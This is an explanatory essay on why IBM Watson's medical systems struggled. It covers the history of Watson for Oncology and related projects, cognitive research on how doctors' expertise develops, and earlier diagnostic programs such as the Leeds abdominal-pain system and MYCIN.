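# Why expert medical reasoning was hard for IBM Watson: facts, practice and clinical judgement

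## IBM Watson's move from a quiz show to medicine

IBM Watson was a computer system that answered questions in ordinary English. A team led by David Ferrucci at IBM built it to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's most successful players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, and the next day IBM announced it would take the technology into health care. Over the following decade IBM and several large hospitals built a series of medical systems on it. The best-known one recommended treatments for cancer patients, and hospitals on five continents signed up for it. That system fell well short of what IBM had promised, and in 2022 the company sold much of its health business to a private equity firm.

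### The quiz-show machine

Watson finished the match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. That week, Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* listed Ferrucci's five measures of progress. The system had to cover an open range of subjects and handle wordplay and tangled grammar. It had to be precise, because wrong answers cost money, and attach a reliable confidence to each answer, because the betting depended on it. It also had to be fast enough to beat a human to the buzzer. During the match it held about 200 million pages of text and was not connected to the internet. Its design, DeepQA, generated many candidate answers to each clue, scored the evidence for each and ranked them by confidence.

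*Jeopardy!* suited a machine like Watson better than most tasks would. A clue is a sentence or two long and contains all the information the contestant will get. The answer is already known and usually written down in many places. Patients' cases do not come in this form. In June 2015, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* quoted Mike Barborak, a Watson engineer, on the obvious thing to ask a medical Watson, which is to read a patient's record of hundreds of pages and say what is wrong. Barborak said that this was a question, but not a good one for Watson.

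### What IBM promised, and why medicine looked promising

In its first announcement, made with the speech-recognition company Nuance, IBM described a doctor asking Watson aloud about an uncertain diagnosis. The system would search the relevant textbooks, earlier cases and latest journal articles, then reply with an answer and a confidence score. Columbia University Medical Center and the University of Maryland School of Medicine were to supply the medical expertise, and a product could be ready in as little as 18 months.

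A year later IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York announced that they would train Watson in cancer. Martin Kohn, IBM's chief medical scientist, thought that the hospital's patients might benefit by the end of 2013 and that the finished product could work anywhere in the world. *IBM, NYC hospital training Watson supercomputer in cancer* (Fitzgerald, 2012), an Associated Press report, included examples from Kohn that went well beyond looking things up. Watson would take into account that one patient felt strongly about not losing her hair, or that another had to live six months to see a daughter's wedding. In October 2013 MD Anderson (2013), the large cancer center in Houston, announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". An IBM sales representative later spoke of software that could find "even new approaches" to treatment, according to a September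 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, also available from Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

The main argument for medicine as Watson's next task was the amount there is to read. IEEE Spectrum estimated that the medical literature doubles in size about every five years, and Kohn cited a rule of thumb that a breakthrough takes 15 years to spread around the world. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that by December 2015 the cancer product had taken in nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, and was adding about 10,000 new articles and data on 100 new clinical trials every month. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each of those articles would need about 1,670 hours a month, more than twice the hours in a month. The timing also helped, because American hospitals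 were moving their records from paper to computers under federal mandates, so software could now take in patient data as well as journals.

Doctors cannot keep up with the medical literature, so IBM's argument was not foolish. But it depends on the assumption that unread text explains a large part of the difference between an ordinary doctor and an excellent one, and IBM did little to defend that assumption in its announcements.

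### Older programs and the terms they left behind

Programs that advise doctors are much older than Watson. Internist-1, from the 1970s, encoded what the physician Jack Myers knew about internal medicine. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules or profiles written down with the help of human experts. Strictly, the *knowledge base* of such a program is its store of explicit rules or disease profiles. The term can also mean a collection of texts, and this broader sense fits Watson best. *Clinical decision support* is the wider term for software that gives a doctor advice or information about a particular patient, including simple automatic alerts.

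Watson could draw on prose that nobody had first turned into rules, but it was less of a break with expert systems than it looked. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the medical Watsons were trying to codify expertise much as Internist-1 had, though with far better tools. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) classed the cancer product as knowledge-based decision support with only limited machine learning in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*.

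In cancer care, the human counterpart of such software is the *tumor board*, or multidisciplinary team, in which specialists from several fields meet to agree on a patient's treatment. Wu and colleagues describe these meetings as the standard of care for complex cancers. They take a lot of doctors' time. At Manipal Hospitals in India, 20 physicians would typically study a case for a week and then discuss it for an hour. S.P. Somashekhar, a doctor there, told STAT that for every case the board took up, there were five it could not. A program that gave comparable advice in seconds would have been useful.

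### Several systems under one name

IBM used the name Watson loosely. Eric Brown, a research director on the project, described it as a "collection of cognitive-computing technologies" that the company combined differently for each use. Besides the machine that played *Jeopardy!*, there are three systems to distinguish, because they had different jobs and ran into different problems.

*WatsonPaths* was a research project with the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. It split a patient case into smaller questions for Watson and combined the answers in a graph, so that a doctor could follow the route from symptoms to conclusion. IBM (2013) presented it as a more natural way for medical experts to work with the machine. The intended users were at first medical students. Fitzhugh, in *IBM and Cleveland Clinic Put Watson to Work*, described a plan to use it in the classroom as a guide to the most and least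 likely answers to real clinical problems. Of all the versions of Watson, this one came closest to the diagnosing "Dr. Watson" of the headlines. A companion project, the Watson EMR Assistant, was designed to summarize electronic medical records. Cleveland Clinic (2016) described the aim of the early work as training the technology to "think" like a doctor.

MD Anderson's *Oncology Expert Advisor* was meant to combine the center's patient and research databases and help doctors choose treatments, starting with leukemia. In *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), MD Anderson said it hoped to use the system eventually in every clinic, whatever the type of cancer. The center shelved the project after more than three years and about $60 million, and the system was never sold.

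*Watson for Oncology*, the product that hospitals bought, came out of the Memorial Sloan Kettering partnership. It rated treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer and did not make diagnoses itself. A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details, clicked "Ask Watson", and got a list of treatments marked green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), with supporting articles. STAT found that the recommendations came from training by Sloan Kettering's doctors, although the articles gave the impression that they came from the literature. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they took. By September 2017, after nearly six years of work, the system covered seven types of cancer, and more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, only two of them in the United States. *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction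 With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani, Rui and colleagues, 2022) names Brazil, China, India, South Korea and Mexico among the countries that adopted it.

People often confuse the two cancer systems and judge Watson for Oncology by the failure at MD Anderson. IBM told STAT that the two efforts were separate. MD Anderson's team wanted its system to learn from patient records, while Sloan Kettering's doctors taught Watson for Oncology their preferences directly.

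### From the first partnership to the sale

- February 2011: Watson won at *Jeopardy!*, and IBM announced its medical project with Nuance.
- March 2012: IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering announced their partnership.
- February 2013: IBM announced its first medical applications. As Taft (2013), in *IBM's Watson Supercomputer Bears Arms to Battle Cancer*, reported, they grew out of separate partnerships with Sloan Kettering, for cancer care, and with the health insurer WellPoint, for utilization management (an insurer's review of whether a proposed treatment is warranted).
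- October 2013: IBM unveiled WatsonPaths on the 15th, and MD Anderson announced the Oncology Expert Advisor on the 18th.
- 2014: IBM began selling Watson for Oncology.
- September 2016: IBM and a Chinese partner, Hangzhou CognitiveCare, announced that 21 hospitals across China would adopt the product, according to The Cancer Letter's *21 Hospitals Around China Will Adopt Watson for Oncology* (2016).
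- February 2017: MD Anderson cancelled its partnership with Watson.
- September 2017: STAT published its investigation of Watson for Oncology.
- 2018: STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of the system's recommendations as unsafe or incorrect.
- April 2019: IBM stopped selling a separate Watson product for drug discovery.
- January 2022: IBM agreed to sell health data and analytics assets to an investment firm, as Francisco Partners (2022), the buyer, announced.
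- June 2022: the sale closed, and the business became a new company, Merative.

The 2018 report did the most damage to Watson's reputation. The bad advice turned up in IBM's internal tests and concerned invented patients, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *IBM pulling the plug on Watson AI sales for drug discovery* (2019); The Register (2019) placed it in beta testing. The report is therefore evidence about the quality of the advice, but does not by itself show that anyone was harmed. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that hospitals in several countries were already using the product when the concerns became public, and that IBM disputed parts of the reporting.

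It is unclear exactly when IBM withdrew Watson for Oncology, but the product was probably fading as a business by 2019. Manipal ended its contract in December 2018. In June 2019, *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* (Song, 2019) reported that the product was quickly losing popularity in South Korean hospitals, which had been among its keenest customers. The 2026 paper treats the system as part of what IBM sold in 2022, but the deal documents give little support for that. In the notice that closed the sale, Francisco Partners (2022) sorted Merative's products into six families and did not name Watson for Oncology. *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) also reported that the core Watson technology stayed with IBM. Emani and colleagues still wrote of the product in the present tense in April 2022, but this proves little because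 journal articles take a long time to appear.

### Facts and experience

Larry Norton, a breast cancer specialist and one of Sloan Kettering's leaders in the 2012 partnership, thought Watson would need more than the medical literature. Norton liked that Watson, unlike medical students, forgot nothing, but expected the "wisdom" to come from the hospital's own patient records. The hospital's specialists had experience of every kind of cancer, and Norton told Fitzgerald that what they actually did was "capturable in the language of our electronic medical records". If so, a machine that could read the records could acquire that experience.

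Three years later, IEEE Spectrum was less hopeful. Its article described a wide gap between the medicine found in textbooks, articles and guidelines and the way a good doctor thinks, which includes picking out the few facts that matter from thousands and handling uncertainty. For some decisions that Sloan Kettering's lung cancer specialists made, no article or guideline yet gave the right answer. Finding it meant watching the doctors practice.

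Some users' experience fits this picture. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, STAT's reporters watched oncologists ask Watson about a 73-year-old with lung cancer. It recommended a chemotherapy regimen they had already chosen. One of them, Sujal Shah, found the accompanying articles useful and reassuring but said the system had not directly helped with the decision. In a Chinese survey that Emani and colleagues cite, 51 oncologists who had used the product gave it 8.1 out of 10 for teaching evidence-based medicine and 7.7 for help with the literature. They gave it 6.4 for decision support, which was what IBM was selling. One would expect such scores if Watson was good at supplying literature but weaker at advising on treatment. The evidence is thin, though, because the survey recorded the opinions of only 51 people, and specialists may mark down any adviser on the part of the job they already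 do well.

Experienced doctors may well know things that no text contains, but that doesn't show that Watson fell short because it lacked this knowledge. It may have failed because hospital records were too messy for software to use, or because the sales force promised more than the engineers had built. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told IEEE Spectrum that improving health care was "not just a technology problem" but also a social and institutional one. If a later system learned mostly from text and still reasoned like a good clinician, then text could have supplied whatever Watson was missing.

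## How doctors' knowledge changes with practice

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada studied how good doctors reason, hoping that medical schools could then teach it. They watched experienced doctors and students examine people trained to play patients. The Michigan State participants thought aloud as they worked, and Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published the results as *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). The McMaster participants watched a videotape of the visit afterwards and told the researchers what they had been thinking. Both groups found that doctors had several possible diagnoses in mind within a few minutes, and then gathered information that would rule them in or out.

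However, students also generated hypotheses. Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that experts produced no more hypotheses than novices, and no sooner. The experts' hypotheses were better, and people whose early guesses were accurate tended to reach the right diagnosis.

Skill also carried over poorly from one case to the next. The correlation between a person's results on two problems was typically between 0.1 and 0.3, so success on one accounted for at most 9% of the variation in success on the other. Elstein called this content specificity, also known as *case specificity*. Some of it must be noise, because a single case is a very short test. Still, if a general diagnostic skill mattered much, a doctor who did well with chest pain should usually do well with jaundice, and the studies showed little sign of that. Some critics doubted that doctors were testing hypotheses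 at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes Christine McGuire's 1985 argument that a diagnosis that "pops" into a doctor's head within moments looks more like pattern-matching. Elstein later had doubts too.

Researchers therefore turned from how doctors reason to what they know. Watson could store more medical text than any doctor, but whether this was an advantage depends on what kind of knowledge separates a good doctor from a student who has read the same books.

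### From mechanisms to illness scripts

The most developed answer came from two Dutch researchers, Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen, working with Norman. In *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise*, Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990) argued that expertise depends less on superior reasoning or deep knowledge of how diseases work than on memories of typical and even actual patients. In *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) described how students develop this expertise.

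Medical students first learn the mechanisms of disease from books and lectures, and build them into *causal networks*. In one such network, bacteria enter the blood, the body responds with fever, the bacteria settle on a heart valve, the valve leaks, and the pulse changes. When given a case, a student works along these links from one symptom to the next, which is slow and takes conscious effort.

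Students begin to take shortcuts once they start seeing patients. After several similar cases, the detailed steps are replaced by a few broader concepts that explain just as much, a process Schmidt and Boshuizen call *encapsulation*. Norman compares it to arithmetic, where someone who has memorized the answer to 14 × 14 does not need the rules of multiplication.

Doctors also learn who tends to get a disease and in what circumstances. Medical schools teach this only superficially, according to *Transitory Stages In the Development of Medical Expertise* (Schmidt, Boshuizen and Hobus, 1988). This knowledge and the encapsulated mechanisms together form an *illness script*, a doctor's organized memory of a disease and how it develops over time. In 1984, Feltovich and Barrows divided these scripts into enabling conditions (such as age, sex, habits and past illnesses), the fault (what has gone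 wrong in the body) and the consequences (complaints, signs and symptoms). An overweight woman of 55 and a thin young man may have the same abdominal pain, but a doctor will think of gallstones sooner for the woman. The doctor also uses the script to decide what else to look for. Examiners later based the script concordance test on this idea, and researchers have since given the test to language models.

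A doctor who fits a script to a particular patient keeps a memory of that patient, and that memory can help with the next similar patient. Doctors can also still use their older knowledge. When they work outside their own specialty, they go back to explaining cases through mechanisms, and Norman found that kidney specialists did the same with very difficult kidney cases. The specialists used far more basic science than novices on those cases and did much better.

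Hobus and colleagues tested how much the patient's background matters in diagnosis. They showed family doctors 32 cases for a limited time, each with a patient chart, a photograph and the main complaint. Experienced doctors diagnosed almost 40% correctly and beginners 27%. In a follow-up, experienced doctors with all the information made twice as many correct diagnoses as beginners. With only the complaint, the experienced doctors' total fell by about half while the beginners' hardly changed, so most of the experienced doctors' advantage had come from the chart and the photograph.

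Schmidt and Boshuizen conclude that doctors acquire this knowledge only through long practice, but the experiments do not show that. Age, occupation and past illness are easy to record, and a textbook can list the diseases they make more likely. The beginners had the same chart but got little from it. Perhaps they had never learned how much weight to give each fact, but someone could in principle have taught them. What doctors learn from practice may also depend on where they work. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* notes that the training setting and the local population affect which scripts a clinician has.

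### One patient, two readers

*On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) uses a case that shows the difference between a student and an experienced doctor. A 27-year-old unemployed man comes to an emergency room after four days of fever and shaking chills. He gets short of breath on the stairs. He volunteers that a cat bit him a week ago and mentions that he lost the sight in his right eye for about 45 seconds. He has a temperature of 41°C, a pulse of 124, puncture wounds in the crook of his left arm, a heart murmur, a small hemorrhage in the left eye and red blood cells in his urine.

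The patient has acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of a heart valve, probably from a dirty needle. The valve leaks, which causes the murmur and the breathlessness. Clots have broken off the valve and lodged in his eye and kidney.

A fourth-year student who had three and a half minutes with the case wrote an explanation that the researchers broke down into 42 statements. The student noticed almost everything and tried to explain nearly all of it, often down to basic physiology. The student also thought the man probably injected drugs, but still attributed the infection to the cat bite, reasoning that the cat had put bacteria into his body and his weakened immune system had failed to clear them.

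An internist (a specialist in adult internal medicine) with 11 years' experience needed ten statements, which covered only a few of the details. None mentioned bacteria, because a phrase like "endocarditis of the aortic valve" already implies them. Another internist, asked to recall the case, wrote of a young man with a septic syndrome, which suggested drug use, and of clots from a damaged heart valve. Hardly any of that wording is in the case, because the internist had remembered a diagnosis instead of the findings.

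The two readers would also expect different things. A doctor who has already recognised "septic" and "injects drugs" has reason to listen for a murmur and look for signs of clots, so the findings in the eye and urine come as confirmation, while the student has two more things to explain. In an explanation prepared with the help of two internists, the researchers call the cat bite "probably a cover-up" for the needle marks. Cat bites do cause infections, so a reader who knows only the medical facts has every reason to use this one in the diagnosis. Discounting it takes some knowledge of what patients say and why.

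Second-year students have even less knowledge to draw on. *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin, 1988) describes a study in which a second-year student, two more advanced students and a family doctor with four years' experience read another case, one card at a time. The patient was a 38-year-old man with a history of depression, heavy drinking and pancreatitis, who now had severe pain in the upper abdomen. The doctor immediately linked the pain to the earlier pancreatitis, the drinking and the mental problems, asked "how is his pancreas? how is his liver?", and set cancer aside as less likely at his age. The second-year student reasoned more from the symptoms and used basic science, which the doctor hardly did. Yet even this student could link symptoms to a likely disease, which is part of what an illness script does,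 before learning all the relevant basic science. The stages therefore overlap more than a simple sequence suggests. The study had only one person at most levels, so the comparison is only an illustration.

### Who remembers the case

In the 1980s researchers hoped to measure medical expertise through memory, as psychologists had done in chess. An expert player who sees a mid-game position for five seconds can typically recall where about 80% of the pieces were, and this kind of recall tracked playing strength better than any other single measure. In medicine, however, several studies found that advanced students remembered more of a written case than either beginners or experienced doctors, which researchers call the *intermediate effect*.

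Schmidt and Boshuizen used the endocarditis case to look for the cause. They divided its 270 words into 71 statements and tested 24 internists, 24 students from each of the second, fourth and sixth years of medical school, and 24 first-year health sciences students who stood in for laypeople. Each person read the case for three and a half minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds, then wrote down everything they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained the illness. The internists diagnosed best. But among people who read for three and a half minutes, medical students in all three years recalled more than the internists. Among those who had 30 seconds, internists and sixth-year students recalled the most. The internists remembered about as much however long they had to read, and their accounts contained five times as many summarizing phrases as those of the sixth-year students. One such phrase,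 "septic condition", covers 26 of the 71 statements.

In a second experiment, 100 people spent either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes saying what they knew about endocarditis, then read the case for 30 seconds. The longer warm-up helped the medical students remember more of the case but made no difference to the internists. This fits the idea that students understand a case by working through mechanisms and internists mostly don't need to. The internists also had more to say about endocarditis than anyone else, so they had not forgotten the mechanisms.

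The explanation is neat, but the effect itself is not very stable. The first experiment had only eight internists at each reading time, too few to show that time made no difference to them. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, Van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) repeated most of the study with four cases. Recall rose steadily with expertise, and shorter reading times reduced everyone's recall, including the experts'. They could not explain why their experts had remembered so much more than the earlier ones. *Recall of medical information by students and doctors* (Claessen and Boshuizen, 1985) is cited in later papers as an example of the effect, but it reported no significant difference between groups in the amount recalled. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) did find the effect in dentistry. *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case* (Wimmers,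 Schmidt and colleagues, 2005) may help reconcile these results. Instructions that made people analyze a case in more detail changed how much experts recalled, but not how much students did, so experts can apparently read a case with or without that detailed analysis.

How much a doctor remembers of a case is a poor guide to the doctor's skill. Norman's explanation is that a doctor gains little from remembering every finding, unlike a chess player, who has to keep track of every piece.

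Other studies also support encapsulation. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, compared what 20 people said while thinking aloud about a pancreatitis case with the explanations they gave afterwards. Experts mentioned fewer mechanisms while thinking aloud, but the concepts they used overlapped more with those in their later explanations (56%, compared with 15% for beginners). This suggests that the experts' working concepts contained the mechanisms. Rikers, Loyens and Schmidt (2004), in *The role of encapsulated knowledge in clinical case representations*, found that family doctors judged whether an item was related to a case faster and more accurately than students, and did best when the item was an encapsulating concept.

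Students with the same habit also seem to diagnose more successfully. Auclair (2007), in *Problem formulation by medical students*, asked 32 third-year students to sum up a complex endocarditis case, and 12 of them made the right diagnosis. Almost all who missed it had listed facts without connecting them. This doesn't prove that summarizing well leads to the diagnosis, since a student who already suspects endocarditis will find the case easier to sum up.

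### Remembered patients

A good textbook might, with effort, hold most of the expert knowledge described so far. Doctors' memories of individual patients are harder to put in a book, and the experiments on these memories are the most striking in this literature.

Allen, Norman and Brooks taught first-year medical students a set of rules for diagnosing skin diseases, then had them practice, with feedback, on 24 slides of six diseases. Some of the later test slides were ambiguous. One showed lichen planus (an itchy rash) on the wrist. One group had practiced on a similar-looking case of lichen planus on the wrist, and the other on a similar-looking case of contact dermatitis in the same place. The students had the rules in front of them during the test, and the rules did not mention location, so both groups should have done equally well. Students who had practiced on the lichen planus case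 diagnosed the test slide correctly 94% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had practiced on the dermatitis case. The earlier slides still influenced the students' diagnoses a week later.

Earlier cases also influence how qualified doctors diagnose. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, reported three experiments with residents (doctors in specialist training) and general practitioners. Seeing one case of a disease helped the doctors diagnose a later one, and it helped more if the two looked alike, so the benefit did not come only from having the disease in mind. The benefit lasted two weeks and was much the same whether doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for the alternatives before choosing.

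To study what changes over a longer career, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, showed 100 slides of 20 common skin conditions to six family medicine residents, six general practitioners and six dermatologists. The residents got 44% wrong, the general practitioners 33% and the dermatologists 14.5%. Errors fell at about the same rate on typical and atypical slides, whereas doctors who were mainly learning the textbook features of each disease should have mastered the typical cases first. When general practitioners returned at least four weeks after seeing some of the slides, they misdiagnosed 46% of new typical slides but 31% of those they had seen once before. For atypical slides, the figures were 60% and 48%.

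Skin disease is very visual, and remembered images may matter less in other specialties. Even in dermatology, *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* attributes about 30% of diagnosis to similarity to specific earlier cases. But in one experiment that Norman reviews, words alone created the resemblance. Residents read ambiguous heart tracings after seeing a heart attack in either a 55-year-old banker or an 80-year-old woman. They all then read a tracing from another 55-year-old banker, who instead had a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Those who had seen the first banker were right 23% of the time, compared with 46% for those who had not. Their experience misled them, since being a banker is no reason to diagnose a heart attack.

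### What doctors cannot tell

Presumably none of those residents would have given the patient's job as a reason for the diagnosis. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007) concluded in *Non-analytical models of clinical reasoning* that doctors at every level, from novice to subspecialist, diagnose partly by matching a patient to an earlier one, and that they are unlikely to be able to observe themselves doing it. An early hunch of this kind can change how a doctor interprets the critical findings.

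Encapsulated knowledge is less tacit than the influence of remembered patients. The internists left bacteria out of their account of endocarditis, but they could discuss the mechanisms at length when asked. An interviewer who wants to put a doctor's expertise into a program can therefore recover much of it by asking follow-up questions, but can't recover the influence of a patient the doctor doesn't know they are thinking of.

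Doctors' later accounts of a case can also misrepresent how they solved it. Patel and Groen claimed that experts reason forward from the findings to the diagnosis, while novices start from a guess and work back. Eva, Norman and Brooks replied that this pattern probably arose because people were asked to explain a case after they had solved it. Someone who already knows the diagnosis can easily explain the case as if they had reasoned directly from the findings.

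None of this shows that some philosophers are right to claim that rules can never capture expertise. Even if a doctor can't state a pattern, a program might still learn it from enough examples.

### When experience does not help

Doctors do not automatically improve with years in practice. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations that related years in practice to the quality of care. In 32 of them, performance fell with experience on every outcome measured, and only two reported a straightforward improvement. Many of the evaluations tested knowledge or adherence to current standards, which favors recent graduates, but the result is still evidence against equating experience with skill. Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) later studied older American hospital patients and found that 10.8% of those treated by doctors under 40 died within 30 days, against 12.1% for doctors aged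 60 and over. Among doctors who treated many patients, the doctor's age made no difference. The study was observational, but it suggests that how much doctors practice now matters more than how long ago they started.

Part of the decline may be ordinary forgetting. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* finds more support for memories fading than for new knowledge crowding out the old. Norton therefore had reason to like that Watson retained everything it stored.

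Some people never improve in the first place, and forgetting does not explain why. *Expertise in Clinical Psychology* compared psychology students, trainee therapists and experienced therapists on a written case of social phobia. Diagnosis improved up to the intermediate students and then leveled off. The experienced therapists remembered less of the case than the trainees, as the intermediate effect would predict, but there was no sign that they diagnosed it better. A short account of a case is therefore not always a sign of expertise.

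The usual explanation is feedback. Norman's review ends by emphasizing *deliberate practice*, working through many well-chosen examples and finding out each time whether one was right, over any particular reasoning strategy. In ordinary work, doctors often see many cases without learning whether they were right. A dermatologist who sends a sample to the laboratory may know within days whether a guess was correct, but an emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened. Therapists see their patients again, but patients get better or worse for many reasons, so the outcome may not show whether the therapist's judgement was right.

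More recent reviews keep most of this account, but not all treat it as settled. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (2020) still describes students as moving from causal networks to other kinds of knowledge, and cites the intermediate effect. *'Tell me what you know'*, a study of what students write when asked to recall a disease, says the details of how expertise develops are not fully understood. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (2022) suggests that explicit teaching could help students learn faster what they now absorb by watching experts. If so, more of a doctor's expertise may be teachable than the traditional long apprenticeship implies.

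Nearly all of this research is about diagnosis, mostly in internal medicine. Norman admits that researchers know little about how doctors decide on treatment. Watson for Oncology, the product that hospitals bought, gave advice about treatment, so the findings apply less directly to it than to WatsonPaths. Cancer treatment is also hard to learn from experience, because a relapse may take years to appear and a doctor never sees how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Specialists at a leading hospital may have excellent judgement about these choices, but their years of practice alone do not prove it.

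## What earlier medical knowledge bases held and what they missed

Researchers had been trying to put medical expertise into software since the 1960s, and by the 1970s they were storing it in different forms. Surgeons in Leeds, England, gave a computer statistics from past patients. At Stanford University, the builders of MYCIN wrote down specialists' rules for treating infections. In Pittsburgh, Jack Myers and his colleagues compiled profiles of hundreds of diseases for INTERNIST-1. Each program performed comparably to hospital doctors in at least one test. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of the field by Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), found few programs, if any, working as consultants to physicians.

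### Patient statistics in Leeds

The Leeds program dealt with acute abdominal pain, a common emergency with a short list of likely causes. F.T. de Dombal and his colleagues stored how often each symptom and sign had occurred in earlier patients with each of seven conditions. These figures are *conditional probabilities*, the chance of a finding given a disease. A doctor needs the reverse, the chance of a disease given the findings, which Bayes' theorem calculates from the stored figures and how common each disease is.

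In the team's 1971 trial, 85 patients turned out to have appendicitis and 149 had pain with no apparent cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of tenderness occurs in 60% of people with appendicitis and 20% of those with unexplained pain. Then 51 of the first group and about 30 of the second would have it. If these are the only two possibilities, a patient with this tenderness has a 63% chance of appendicitis (51 out of 81). The program did the same calculation for all its findings and all seven conditions.

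The trial covered 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit. The researchers entered the findings recorded by a registrar (a surgeon in training) and kept the computer's answer from the doctors. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program correctly identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors identified 75. Eight patients had conditions outside the program's list, so it could not diagnose them correctly.

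The program was much less accurate in other hospitals. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight British centres. The computer was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases they could check. More junior doctors collected the findings than in the original trial, which may explain part of the drop. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program at three Scottish hospitals and found it 48% to 59% accurate, against 65% for the doctors. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

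Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) found the same pattern when they pooled the evidence on the Leeds program and its rivals in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*. The diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed as when they tested it at an independent centre. It was three times as high when a tool's developers did the testing as when others did.

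The invented example shows this *brittleness*, meaning good performance that breaks down under slightly different conditions. At a hospital where appendicitis is half as common, the same tenderness means a 40% chance of appendicitis instead of 63%. If appendicitis is as common as in the original example but doctors press harder, and so record tenderness in 40% of patients with unexplained pain, the chance falls from 63% to 46%. The stored numbers therefore depend on how doctors examine patients as well as on the disease. Collecting data more widely did not solve the problem, since the eight-centre study already used records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

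Even so, doctors at the eight centres improved. The first doctor to see a patient was right 45.6% of the time before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards, and the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. But Adams and colleagues also had some doctors use only the program's data form, a structured list of what to ask and look for. The form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7% in that comparison, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came from making inexperienced doctors examine patients systematically. Liu and colleagues later estimated that a paper checklist would be at least 100 times as cost-effective as a computer.

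### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN's builders tried to capture the judgement of infectious disease specialists in if-then rules. In plain English, one rule is that if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain violet stain) and round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It records how strongly a specialist thought the evidence supported the conclusion, so it required no patient statistics.

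MYCIN combined the certainty factors of its rules with simple arithmetic. If one rule gives a conclusion a factor of 0.7 and a second rule gives it 0.4, the second closes 40% of the gap left by the first, and the total is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The program worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to establish whether the patient had an infection that needed treatment, so it searched for rules that could settle that question, then for rules that could settle their conditions. When no rule could supply an answer, it asked the user.

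*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes an unusually careful test at Stanford. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, shuffled the prescriptions and sent them to eight outside experts, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer.

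| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where at least five of the eight experts accepted the treatment (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings, in a test of just ten cases. But the five specialists averaged 55.5%, so the program was at least comparable to them, and it never failed to cover a treatable organism. The low scores overall reflect how much the experts disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators recommended penicillin, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

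The test left out a large part of a specialist's work, because someone had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts. Meningitis is also a narrow subject, and rules become harder to manage as the subject grows. Schwartz and colleagues explain that whoever writes a rule has to anticipate how it will interact with all the others, and that new rules often interfered with old ones in ways that were hard to repair. They thought even a single field like internal medicine was probably too broad to capture in rules.

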